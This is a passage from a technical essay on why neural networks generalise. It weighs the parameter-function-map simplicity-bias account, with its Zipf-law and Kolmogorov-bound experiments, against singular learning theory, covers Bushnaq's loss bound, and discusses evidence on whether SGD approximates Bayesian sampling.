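Ard Louis, a physicist at Oxford, and several collaborators explain generalisation without appealing to the geometry of the loss. They start from P(f), the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute the function f. They argue that in a neural network P(f) is exponentially larger for simple functions than for complicated ones. A learner that begins with this prior and discards every function that contradicts the training data will probably be left with a simple function. If the real pattern in the data is also simple, the learner generalises. Skalse, who prefers this approach to singular learning theory, helped develop it as a co-author of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020).

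### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested the idea on a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and they checked that the network can compute almost all of them. They then drew its weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared.

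If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up over and over. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the one in place r had a probability close to

1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r).

Word frequencies roughly follow the same inverse relation between frequency and rank, which linguists call Zipf's law. The formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and the millionth most common about 1 in 89 million. Drawing the weights from other distributions made very little difference.

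If the law holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, the most and least probable differ by about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation. Ten billion draws turn up only about the hundred million most probable functions, which by the formula hold about a fifth of the total probability. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Louis's group, defends the extrapolation by pointing to the constant in front of 1/r. The probabilities of all functions, including the unseen ones, must add up to 1, and this fixes the constant. In a similar test with 100 inputs, replacing 1/r with 1/r^1.1 would have made the constant seven times larger, which did not fit the data.

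Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's outputs in a fixed order as a string of 128 bits and measured the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity. This counts the distinct substrings needed to build the string, much as a file compressor does. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Results were similar when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, or by two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. They also sampled labellings of 1,000 CIFAR10 images from a four-layer convolutional network. The probability of a labelling correlated closely with an estimate of how many images lie near a boundary between classes.

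### Why a probable function must be simple

The theoretical part of the account is an upper bound on probability:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

Here K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as the Lempel–Ziv measure, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on the function.

To see why, suppose a function has a probability of 1 in 1,000. At most 1,000 functions can be that probable, since probabilities add up to 1. We can therefore specify the function by describing the network and how its weights are drawn, telling a computer to rank all the functions by probability, and giving the function's place in the ranking. The place takes about ten bits here, and about log₂(1/P(f)) bits in general. So K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, is at most that many bits plus the length of the description of the map. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+b), where b covers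 the description of the map. The factor a enters because a compressor measures complexity in somewhat different units.

The bound is related to Leonid Levin's 1974 coding theorem, which concerns a universal computer that reads random bits as its program. The theorem gives upper and lower limits on the probability of an output, both constant multiples of 2^(−K). The lower limit holds because the output's shortest program is K bits long, so random bits begin with it with probability 2^(−K). A neural network is not a universal computer, so only the upper limit carries over.

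The argument requires the map to have a short description. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes that an arbitrarily complex map could give any output any probability, as happened to the learning coefficient when a polynomial model had 300 random bits built in. The description of a network's map stays short however many weights the network has, so Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that P(f) should hardly change as the network grows. This would explain why extra weights need not cause overfitting.

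But a map can satisfy the bound without any bias. If each of the 2¹²⁸ functions had a probability of exactly 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound would hold with a = 1 and a small b, because no function takes much more than 128 bits to write down. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their argument doesn't prove that maps are biased, only that any bias will follow the bound. They add that random draws usually give functions whose probability is close to the bound. This is true because the numbers 2^(−K) add up to at most 1 over all functions, so the chance of drawing a function whose probability is more than 1,000 times below its 2^(−K) is at most 1 in 1,000. The same holds for the unbiased map, where nearly every draw gives a function of close to maximum complexity.

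Polynomials also satisfy the bound, once we round their coefficients so that the functions can be counted. The map from parameters to functions has a short description in ordinary polynomial regression, and also in Skalse's fifteen-weight model, which gave x⁴ about 120 times the probability of the constant 1. That factor is about seven bits, small enough to fit within the constant b. The bound therefore can't explain why neural networks generalise better than polynomials, which was the question Skalse raised about singular learning theory.

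*Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (Pointing, 2024) describes circuits that all have short descriptions, though only some have a useful bias. A quantum neural network is a circuit of adjustable quantum gates, trained much like an ordinary network. Pointing proved that if each input enters the circuit as its own basis state, a fully expressive circuit computes every Boolean function with equal probability. Encoding the inputs in the amplitudes of the quantum state produced a bias towards simple functions, but the circuit could no longer compute some functions, including parity, which is 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1.

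### Turning the bias down

The evidence for the account is therefore mainly experimental. In the 2018 work, nothing the researchers changed had much effect on the bias, so some other property of the network might have been responsible for good generalisation. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varies the bias in networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units, on the same seven-input problem, by drawing each weight from a normal distribution whose standard deviation σ ranges from 1 to 8. As σ grows, such a network enters the chaotic regime, in which a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until the outputs are nearly unrelated. ReLU networks do not respond this way, and their bias barely changes with σ.

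The team trained networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, networks that started with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than networks that started with σ = 8. Over 1,000 random starts, the σ = 1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks usually learned a more complex one. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

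The prior at σ = 8 still favours simple functions strongly. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and there are few of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each falls as 2^(−αK), the total probability at complexity K is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1 the exponentials cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability, which is what they found at σ = 1. With α = 0.9, the functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as probable as those of complexity 20.

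This gives the proponents a more exact claim than "networks prefer simple functions". The preference must be strong enough to offset the growing number of complicated functions, and it is just about strong enough in a well-initialised network.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted which functions trained networks would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so one with 10% errors fits 64 examples about 0.1% of the time. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied it by the prior for that level. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that trained networks learned, at both values of σ and for training sets of 32, 64 and 100 examples. The match at both values of σ is important because σ affects training as well as the prior.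 Since the calculation doesn't involve gradient descent, the match suggests that most of the effect comes from the prior, but it doesn't settle how closely gradient descent follows such a prior in larger networks.

The evidence is less direct for photographs and handwritten digits, because nobody can calculate these probabilities for such large problems. Fully connected tanh networks made more test errors on both kinds of image as σ and depth increased. Corrupting a quarter or half of the digits' training labels, which makes the target more complex, shrank the advantage of the more strongly biased network, as in the seven-input problem.

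Mingard's thesis turns the requirement on the strength of the bias into a theorem. Suppose the probability of the function at rank r is proportional to 1/r^α, and rank the functions in the most helpful order possible, by how closely they agree with the target. If α is below 1, a Bayesian learner that fits its training data exactly still has a test error above zero, however large the problem. The least possible error ε, when the learner trains on a fraction q of all inputs, satisfies

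log(1/ε − 1) = α · log(1/((1−q)ε) − 1).

If the learner trains on half of all inputs, the minimum error is about 0.2% for α = 0.9, 5% for α = 0.8 and 29% for α = 0.5. This lower limit disappears when α is 1 or more. If α is above 1, the prior is too concentrated on its most probable functions, and a learner that allows for some label noise will underfit exponentially many targets. Zipf's law (α = 1) is the boundary between these two failures, and the thesis shows that Solomonoff's prior over programs also approaches Zipf's law.

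### Fink's layered machines

Mingard states that the bias of ordinary networks towards simple functions has been observed but not proved. Thomas Fink has proved such a bias for a different kind of layered system. Each node in Fink's machine computes a Boolean function of all k nodes in the layer below, chosen at random from all possible ones. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink (2026) argues that as layers are added, the distribution of the machine's overall function moves towards algorithmic probability, the 2^(−K) rule of the coding theorem. After a critical depth, the distribution collapses onto the two constant functions, always true and always false.

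With k inputs, the overall function has a truth table of ℓ = 2^k entries. Suppose that w of the ℓ entries in the top node's table are 1. The random layer beneath sends each input to one of these entries at random, so each output is 1 with probability w/ℓ, independently of the others. Each further layer repeats this resampling, so the number of ones drifts up and down. If it reaches 0 or ℓ, it stays there and the function remains constant. The same mathematics describes genetic drift, in which a gene variant in a small population eventually dies out or takes over.

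*Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (2026) contains Fink's full derivation and a check of it against more than four billion machine configurations. With two inputs and four layers, each constant function has a probability of 31%, compared with 6.25% if all sixteen functions were equally likely. The function "a and b" has a probability of 3.0%, and the functions "a" and "a or b but not both" have probabilities of 2.3% each.

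Before the collapse, the machine passes through a stage in which each possible number of ones is about equally likely. There are ℓ + 1 such numbers, and C(ℓ, w) functions share each number w, so a function with w ones has a probability of about

1 / ((ℓ + 1) · C(ℓ, w)).

The base-2 logarithm of the inverse of a function's probability is the number of bits needed to specify w and then pick out one function among those with w ones. Fink treats this number as the function's information content I, so the function's probability is 2^(−I). He puts the critical depth, at which the constants begin to dominate, at about 1.4 × 2^k layers. This is 177 layers for seven inputs and about 1.5 million layers for twenty inputs, so the theorem doesn't describe networks of the depths engineers build.

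A more serious limitation is that a function's probability depends only on its number of ones. A function with few ones is probable, but one that is 1 for half the inputs is improbable, however regular it is. Pointing calls this a bias towards low entropy, and regards it as trivial because it amounts to guessing the more common answer. An ordinary network also favours functions such as the alternating string 0101…, which has as many ones as zeros and copies the last input. In Fink's machine with seven inputs, at the stage just described, copying an input is about one-ninth as likely as it would be if all functions were equally probable.

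### Different measures of simplicity

This difference shows how much the account depends on the researchers' choice of complexity measure. Another result in Mingard's thesis makes this explicit, using a two-layer network whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit represents a clause, such as "input 1 is on and input 3 is off", and the output is 1 if any clause holds, or the reverse, depending on a random sign. Every setting of the weights is therefore a logical formula, an OR of ANDs. The natural measure of a function's complexity is the number of conditions (literals) in its shortest such formula. The table applies this measure and Fink's to four functions of seven inputs.

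| Function | Ones among 128 outputs | Literals in the shortest formula | Probability by Fink's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if all inputs are 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Copy the first input | 64 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Parity of all inputs | 64 | 448 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| A random table with 64 ones | 64 | at most 448 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

A programmer could write any of the first three functions in one line, and only the random table needs a long program. But parity is as complex as a function of seven inputs can be when measured by the number of literals. Pointing also classes parity as complex by the Lempel–Ziv measure.

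Parity is also very rare among random networks of Mingard's type. The smallest one that can compute every function of four inputs has eight hidden units with four weights each. To compute parity, the eight units must represent eight particular clauses, in any order, which happens in 8! of 81⁸ draws, or about one in 46 billion. The average probability of the 65,536 functions is one in 65,536, so parity is about 700,000 times less likely than average, even though a very short program can compute it. The upper bound permits this. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), simple outputs with low probability are typical of maps that are not universal computers, and the further an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it.

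The effect also appears in learning. Mingard used a Bayesian sampler to fit the restricted network to parities of one to seven of its seven input bits. Given enough examples, it learned parities of up to four bits, but it never did better than chance on six or seven. A penalty on nonzero weights improved the results for parities of up to four bits by favouring shorter formulas more strongly than P(f) alone does.

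Mingard and colleagues reply that the choice of measure has little effect on their main results, since several measures of complexity correlate with probability. The 2018 experiment found that this is true for most functions. But the correlation does not establish that the bias is towards short programs in particular, and parity is a counterexample. Valle Pérez and colleagues said at the outset that the measures can detect different regularities, and left open which best captures the regularity of real data.

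Modular addition raises the same difficulty. Its program is short, but measures based on frequency count it as complicated because its output jumps as the inputs change. *Neural Redshift* (2024) uses such a measure, along with polynomial order and compressibility, to compare randomly initialised networks of many designs. It reports that reducing the usual bias towards simple functions can help a network learn complex ones, with modular arithmetic as the example.

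### What makes networks biased

The same study traces the bias to ReLU units, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the signals within a layer). ReLU networks keep their bias at any depth and weight scale. With other activation functions, the strength of the bias depends on the size of the weights, and a network that represents its function through Fourier components does not have the bias. The bias is therefore a property of commonly used designs rather than of neural networks in general.

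Mingard replies that if a prior much flatter than Zipf's law cannot generalise, engineers would have dropped the designs that produce one because they performed badly. This could explain why all the successful designs that the thesis examines, including transformers, convolutional networks and networks for graph data, follow the same law. It is a plausible account of how the field arrived at biased networks, but it doesn't explain how the components produce the bias.

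The thesis looks at very wide networks, whose outputs behave like correlated normal variables when the weights are random. Suppose the raw outputs for any two of 100 inputs have a correlation of 1/2. Each output then behaves like the sum of a random number shared by all 100 and an independent one of its own. All the outputs are positive when the negative of the shared number is smaller than each of the 100 individual numbers. These 101 numbers are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and the probability is 1/101. If the outputs were independent, it would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Correlation between outputs is therefore enough to make a few functions far more probable than the rest. In the chaotic regime, very deep networks with very large weights lose this correlation, and all functions become equally likely.

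Every network that follows Zipf's law in Mingard's main comparison has typical correlations of at least about 1/2. But the mechanism explains the law better than it explains simplicity. When every pair of inputs has a correlation of exactly 1/2, each number of positive outputs is equally likely, which is the distribution that Fink's machine approaches before it collapses. Mingard calls this a bad prior because it contains no information about the inputs, and concludes that Zipf's law is necessary for good learning but not sufficient. Good learning also depends on which functions come first in the ranking. That order differs between fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets on the same images, and no general theory predicts it.

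Mingard and colleagues limit their claim accordingly. They want to explain why large networks generalise at all, and they treat why one architecture does better than another as a separate question. They also accept that gradient descent may add other biases, and that learning new internal features during training probably explains why neural networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

A more ambitious proposal would explain why the favoured functions should be the ones with short programs. In the dialogue *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, Lucius Bushnaq suggests that a model has to be able to imitate, at least roughly, a universal computer with limited running time, with its parameters acting as programs. Levin's theorem gets its lower limit from this kind of condition, which is missing from the bound on P(f). The condition would also separate networks from polynomials,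 which can't run programs in this way. The dialogue does not prove that ordinary networks meet the condition, and describes its argument as involving "a lot of hand waving".

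## Whether the two explanations compete

Both accounts concern how much of parameter space lies near a solution. The prior account concerns the amount itself, P(f), while singular learning theory concerns how fast that amount shrinks as one demands a closer match. We can plot −log₂V(ε), the number of bits needed to specify the region with error below ε, against the number of times ε has halved. The curve's height is the quantity that matters in the prior account, and its slope is the learning coefficient λ. Vaintrob draws a similar connection in *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, saying that singular learning theory adds details about the prior's geometry.

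### Height and slope

The table gives −log₂V(ε) for three hypothetical solutions that fit the data equally well. X starts at 10 bits and has λ = 2, Y starts at 20 bits and has λ = 4, and Z starts at 50 bits and has λ = 1.

| Tolerance ε | Bits for X (λ = 2) | Bits for Y (λ = 4) | Bits for Z (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ (about 10⁻³) | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about 10⁻⁶) | 50 | 100 | 70 |
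| 2⁻³⁰ (about 10⁻⁹) | 70 | 140 | 80 |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ (about 10⁻¹²) | 90 | 180 | 90 |
| 2⁻⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁵) | 110 | 220 | 100 |

A learner with n examples can distinguish errors down to about 1/n, so the row for ε = 1/n gives the approximate ranking in the posterior. X ranks above Y in every row and has the lower λ, so height and slope agree on their order. Z has the lowest λ, but at a million examples X has about a million times as much posterior probability as Z. Z overtakes X only at about a trillion examples. The narrow basin with a flat floor behaved the same way in the two-basin model.

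Height and slope agree when solutions differ only in how many weights they fix. If a solution fixes k weights, leaves the rest free, and needs b bits to specify each fixed weight, its height is kb. Halving the squared error takes another half bit per fixed weight, so the slope is k/2. Both grow with k. The two measures can disagree when one solution works only if its weights lie in an unusually small region, even at a coarse tolerance.

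In the experiment by Valle Pérez and colleagues with seven binary inputs, the learning coefficient λ is zero for every function if we measure error by the fraction of the 128 inputs that a network gets wrong. No error lies strictly between 0 and 1/128, so V(ε) equals P(f) for any ε below 1/128. By their formula, −log₂ P(f) is about 6.5 bits for the most common function and 26.4 bits for the millionth most common. The free energy formula still holds, but the preference for some functions over others comes entirely from its constant term, −log P(f). λ becomes informative again when the network's outputs are probabilities or real numbers and the loss depends on their exact values.

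### Bushnaq's bound

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound on prediction error that contains both height and slope. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a box in parameter space, receives inputs one at a time, and predicts a yes-or-no label for each by averaging over its posterior. We choose any reference setting w* and any tolerance ε. The neighbourhood of w* consists of the settings whose log-probabilities, in bits, differ from those of w* by at most ε for every possible input and both labels. Let C be the number of bits it takes to specify this neighbourhood, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of its share of the prior. Then, for any number of examples N,

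learner's total loss ≤ C + Nε + total loss of w*.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Multiply together the probabilities that the learner gave to the N correct labels. Because the learner updates by Bayes' rule, this product equals the probability that a single parameter setting gives to all N labels, averaged over the prior. The learner's total loss is minus the logarithm of that average.
2. Discard every setting outside the neighbourhood of w*. No setting contributes a negative amount, so the average can only fall, and its minus logarithm can only rise.
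3. Each remaining setting gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it, and so gives all N labels at least 2^(−Nε) times as much. The neighbourhood has a share 2^(−C) of the prior. The average is therefore at least 2^(−C) · 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives to all the labels. Taking minus logarithms gives the bound.

If the network's outputs are definite labels, we can set ε to zero. C then reduces to −log₂P(f), the main quantity in the prior account, and the total loss on data that f generates is at most that many bits. For the millionth most common function in the seven-input experiment, this bound is 26.4 bits over all 128 inputs.

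When outputs are probabilities, the best ε depends on how much data there is. Suppose C is 2,000 bits at ε = 1 and rises by 100 bits whenever ε halves. At a million examples, the best ε is about 0.00014 and the bound is 3,420 bits, or 0.0034 bits per label. Of these 3,420 bits, 2,000 come from the height of C at ε = 1 and the rest from its slope. At 10,000 examples the bound is 0.28 bits per label. At 1,000 examples the bound is 2,424 bits in total, which is useless because assigning each label a probability of 1/2 gives only 1,000 bits.

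Unlike the λ/n law, the bound holds at every N, not just asymptotically, and doesn't require the inputs to be independent draws from one distribution. Bushnaq's example is a classifier trained on photographs of animals outdoors that then receives photographs taken indoors. If some setting w* predicts both kinds well, the learner's total loss over both is still bounded, but the bound doesn't restrict when the loss occurs. If the bound is 3,420 bits, the learner could predict the outdoor photographs almost perfectly and then guess at random on some 3,000 indoor ones.

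The drawback is a strict definition of the neighbourhood, whose members must agree with w* on every possible input, whereas V(ε) requires only a small average error on the training distribution. Bushnaq notes that excluding inputs the learner will never receive, such as images above a certain brightness, relaxes this requirement and may make C smaller.

If w* gives the true probabilities, the definitions imply that C is at least as large as −log₂V(ε), whereas Bushnaq presumes that it would tend to be smaller. Any setting that stays within ε of w* on every input then also has an average excess loss of at most ε, so the neighbourhood of w* lies inside the region that V(ε) measures.

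A model with one weight shows the size of the gap. Let w be uniform between −1 and 1, let the inputs x be uniform on the same range, and let the model give the label "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). If the true labels are coin flips, w* = 0 is exactly right. At ε = 0.01 bits, C is 6.2 bits and −log₂V(ε) is 1.3 bits. At ε = 0.0001 bits, they are 12.8 and 4.6. Each time ε halves, C rises by one bit and −log₂V(ε) by half a bit, because a small change in w shifts the log-probabilities in proportion to the change but raises the average loss in proportion to the square of the change. So in this model the bound's logarithmic term is twice the λ log n term in the free energy formula.

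The bound also doesn't provide a way to measure C in a real network. Bushnaq asks whether C follows a volume law with its own coefficient, and whether Langevin sampling could estimate it, as it does the LLC. This estimate seems harder to get than the LLC's, because the sampler uses an average loss on data, while C depends on the worst case over all inputs.

### Comparing a network with a universal computer

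The same three steps work for a learner that averages over programs instead of weights. Bushnaq considers a version of Solomonoff induction restricted to programs within fixed limits on length, running time and memory. Its total loss is at most the loss of any program within those limits plus that program's length in bits. Changing to another universal computer again adds only the length of a simulating program, if the new computer has enough extra time and memory.

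Bushnaq offers two conjectures about whether switching between a network and a computer adds similarly little loss. The first is that the computer's total loss would be at most that of any parameter setting w*, plus C, the length of a description of the architecture, and a small term for rounding. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, since a computer with enough time can simulate any network to any precision.

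The second conjecture is that the network can match the computer. For any program within the limits, the network's total loss would be at most the sum of the program's total loss, the program's length, the bits needed to build the computer inside the network, and Nε. This is the direction that would explain generalisation, because it would give a trained network the guarantees of Solomonoff induction, at least if it learned by Bayesian updating. Bushnaq says the conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures. In his derivation, any family of functions with adjustable parameters counts as a "neural network", including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves like a prior over programs.

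Bushnaq originally thought that the ability to simulate a computer would be enough. Recurrent networks have this ability, as do transformers that feed their output back in as input, but his proof for transformers stalled. Under *From SLT to AIT*, he illustrates the difficulty with a transformer that stores a program with one ReLU unit per bit. A short program leaves many units unused, and a large negative bias keeps each of them switched off. Their other weights can then vary, but only while they stay too small to overcome the bias, which must itself stay negative. The conjecture requires the unused weights to be completely free. If they aren't, the bound includes the program's length multiplied by some factor greater than 1.

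The factor can be very large. In the discussion of his earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, Bushnaq gave a construction in which each bit of the program fixes 4.5 + 2.5d weights, where d is the width of the vector that carries information between layers. If d is 1,000 and each weight has 16 bits, each bit of the program fixes about 40,000 bits of weights, so a 10,000-bit program fixes about 400 million. Bushnaq called the construction very inefficient and expected to improve it.

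Murfet objected to the sketch because program length enters ordinary Solomonoff induction through the prior. In a model with continuous parameters, the prior affects only the constant term of the free energy, while λ multiplies log n, and he saw no reason to care mainly about the smaller term. Bushnaq answered that he gives all weights the same uniform prior, rather than building program length into it, and that shorter programs leave more weights free. Each bit of the program fixes a certain number of weights, and specifying those weights more precisely takes more bits, so he expects program length to appear in the term that grows with log n, roughly in the place of λ.

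Murfet accepted this as an upper bound on λ, like the one he had proved with Clift and Wallbridge. He doubted that λ would even approximately equal program length, because error correction can make λ lower. In Bushnaq's construction, height and slope both grow with program length, so the two explanations would rank programs built this way in the same order.

Neither conjecture covers every network in common use. A comment under *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* describes Bayesian learning of Boolean functions with extremely wide networks, under one standard way of scaling the random weights. The commenter roughly calculates that such a learner amounts to regression on a fixed list of parity functions and generalises more like a polynomial fit than like Solomonoff induction, but warns that this may be wrong. If the calculation is right, a prior over functions is not enough for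 good generalisation, and the conditions on the architecture have to include how its weights are scaled.

### Whether either account makes the other unnecessary

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse argues that the learning coefficient, λ, is redundant. He writes that the theory's explanation of generalisation needs two added assumptions: that the parameter-function map favours simple functions, and that regions with a low λ usually correspond to simple functions. He thinks both are likely to be true, but says the first alone is enough to explain generalisation.

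The argument is logically valid. If P(f) is much higher for simple functions, a Bayesian learner will tend to find them, whatever the local geometry of the loss. But it assumes that P(f) is higher for these functions, which is what needs explaining. Louis (2024) presents the map's exponential bias as a hypothesis inspired by algorithmic information theory, and the upper bound on P(f) does not prove it. The counts of working and spare units in tanh networks, and the effect of depth in linear networks, at least partly explain why a map should have such a bias.

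A comment under Skalse's post contains an example of such a reason. The commenter supposed that a network with three hidden units generated the data and that the learner has four, so the spare unit lowers λ, as it does in the tanh networks. The commenter thought this was closer to a proof in singular learning theory than to one in Skalse's framework. Skalse replied that one could probably turn it into a proof in either, assuming that a small network generated the data and that learning is Bayesian. The argument relies on counting free parameters, and one can express the result as a height or as a slope.

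Murfet argues that the reduction to λ is not trivial, because it links test error to a quantity that researchers can measure near a single trained network. This is a practical advantage over P(f). Random sampling will not find a function whose probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, whereas the LLC estimator needs only the trained weights and some data. But the estimator measures the slope at one tolerance and gives little information about the height, which a researcher also needs to explain why training found this solution and not another.

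Another commenter under Skalse's post gave both accounts a limited role, which seems right. In the commenter's view, any map with a short description gives very complicated functions little probability, and λ helps to estimate how much volume a particular function has. But neither account explains why neural networks have fewer blind spots than polynomials, where a blind spot is a simple, useful function to which the map gives almost no volume.

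In comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman agrees with Louis's group that the map strongly favours simple functions, and attributes this "basically" to the degeneracy that singular learning theory describes. Furman also warns that saying learning favours a low LLC, and therefore simplicity, is a tautology if "simple" just means "low LLC". The prior account can be circular in the same way, because defining a function's complexity as −log₂P(f) makes simple functions probable by definition. Valle Pérez and colleagues avoided this by measuring complexity with a file-compression method that does not depend on the network. A claim about λ needs a similarly independent measure, such as the rank of a linear map or the number of units that a target requires.

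Furman also gives a reason to keep λ that doesn't depend on the size of P(f). P(f) adds up the volumes of all the parameter settings that compute f, whatever algorithm they use. If one algorithm for f occupies 2⁻⁶⁰ of the prior and another occupies 2⁻⁷⁰, P(f) is almost exactly 2⁻⁶⁰ with or without the second. This doesn't matter for predicting a Bayesian learner's outputs. But Furman points out that two settings that compute the same function can behave differently in further training, because their neighbourhoods differ. Anyone who wants to know which algorithm a network has learned must compare regions of parameter space, and could do so by their height, their slope, or both.

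### What would separate them

At a given number of examples, total free energy determines the posterior, so among solutions that fit equally well, the one with the greater height in bits always has less posterior probability. An experiment can't refute that part of the prior account without refuting Bayes' rule, but it can test whether differences in height come mostly from differences in λ, multiplied by log n, or mostly from the constant term.

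A spring 2026 discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* centred on this point. A defender of singular learning theory argued that people use such expansions successfully across mathematics and physics, and that theory alone cannot establish when they are accurate. A critic guessed in reply that, in most reasonable cases, a Bayesian network already generalises correctly at sample sizes where the supposedly lower-order terms still outweigh the leading ones. The critic held this view strongly for extremely wide networks and fairly strongly for networks with somewhat more weights than examples, but agreed that the argument so far was not conclusive. The critic also thought that the expansions can be checked by working out particular cases on paper, and suspected that some estimators of λ do not measure λ.

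The decisive experiment would therefore use a network with more weights than examples. Researchers would find the sample size at which the posterior begins to generalise, then split the free energy difference between the generalising solution and its strongest rival into the part due to λ log n and the rest. Sampling at a series of temperatures, from the prior up to the full weight of the data, gives each solution's free energy, which is the integral of the average loss over those temperatures. The slope of the average loss at the end of the series gives λ.

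The evidence so far is mixed and comes from small or idealised systems. In the small network whose posterior switches from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples, the difference in λ contributed 9.6 nats at the switch and the estimated constant contributed 2.75, so the leading term mattered most. In the mean-field analysis of modular addition, the leading term does not come from a singular basin.

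If the λ term dominates in large networks too, Furman is right that degeneracy produces the bias in P(f), and measurements of λ would show which solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. If the constant dominates, λ could still describe how quickly test error falls as data accumulate, but the coarse structure of the parameter-function map would explain why the learner settled on a simple function.

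## What gradient descent does, and what has been measured in trained networks

Both explanations describe a Bayesian learner, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD starts from a single random setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. The posterior can explain what a trained network does only if SGD reaches solutions with roughly the probabilities that the posterior assigns them. This is the first premise of the argument from degeneracy, and the prior account also depends on it.

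### When SGD would sample from a posterior

The premise that SGD approximately samples from the posterior has a basis in physics. Suppose a particle slides downhill on the loss while random kicks of constant strength push it equally in every direction. After a long time, the probability of finding it at a point is proportional to exp(−loss/T), where the strength of the kicks sets the temperature T. At the right temperature, this distribution is the posterior. SGD also gets random kicks, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like the particle if this noise had the same strength in all directions and at all points. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) studies SGD with a constant step size as it bounces around a single optimum. It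 shows how to choose the settings so that the distribution of SGD's positions approximates the posterior there.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that in real networks the noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves steeply. They also describe what happens without noise. If the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the posterior is ten times as wide in the flatter direction. If many copies of the network start from a standard normal distribution and descend for ten units of time, their spread is about 0.9 in the flatter direction and 0.00005 in the steeper one, a ratio of about 20,000.

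For these reasons, Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false that training samples from the posterior. They find it more reasonable to claim only that SGD ends up in each low-loss region with probability proportional to the region's share of the prior, however it behaves within the region. This weaker claim would be enough for the simplicity argument, which concerns the region SGD ends up in.

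### Counting the functions that training finds

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* tests the premise by comparing how often training and Bayesian sampling produce particular labellings of the same images. Mingard and co-authors trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training digits and stopping once the network classified all of them correctly. They did this a million times from different random starts, each time recording how the network labelled 100 further digits, which have about 10³⁰ possible labellings. They also drew a million labellings from the posterior of an infinitely wide network, whose outputs follow a normal distribution that can be calculated.

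SGD and the posterior gave very similar results. The average probability of a labelling is 10⁻³⁰, but the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities under SGD and under the posterior usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. The average error on new digits was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

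The team found similar correlations for other optimisers, for pictures of clothes, and for film reviews. The average error still depended on the details of training. With the optimiser Adam, it was 1.13% for batches of 32 digits and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches reduced it to 2.14%.

The agreement weakened considerably when the team randomised 20% of the training labels. The posterior then misclassified 5.8% of the new digits and SGD 13.4%. The labellings found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's, so SGD often reached functions with hardly any posterior probability. The team argues that SGD follows the posterior only when the posterior's bias is strong enough to outweigh the other influences on training, and that noisy labels weaken that bias.

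This is good evidence for premise 1 on easy tasks with clean labels. It has less to do with singular learning theory, because the reference is an infinitely wide network and nobody compared the learning coefficients of the functions. The result doesn't support premise 2, that the posterior favours solutions with a low λ, or premise 3, that a low λ means a simple algorithm.

### Guessing the weights at random

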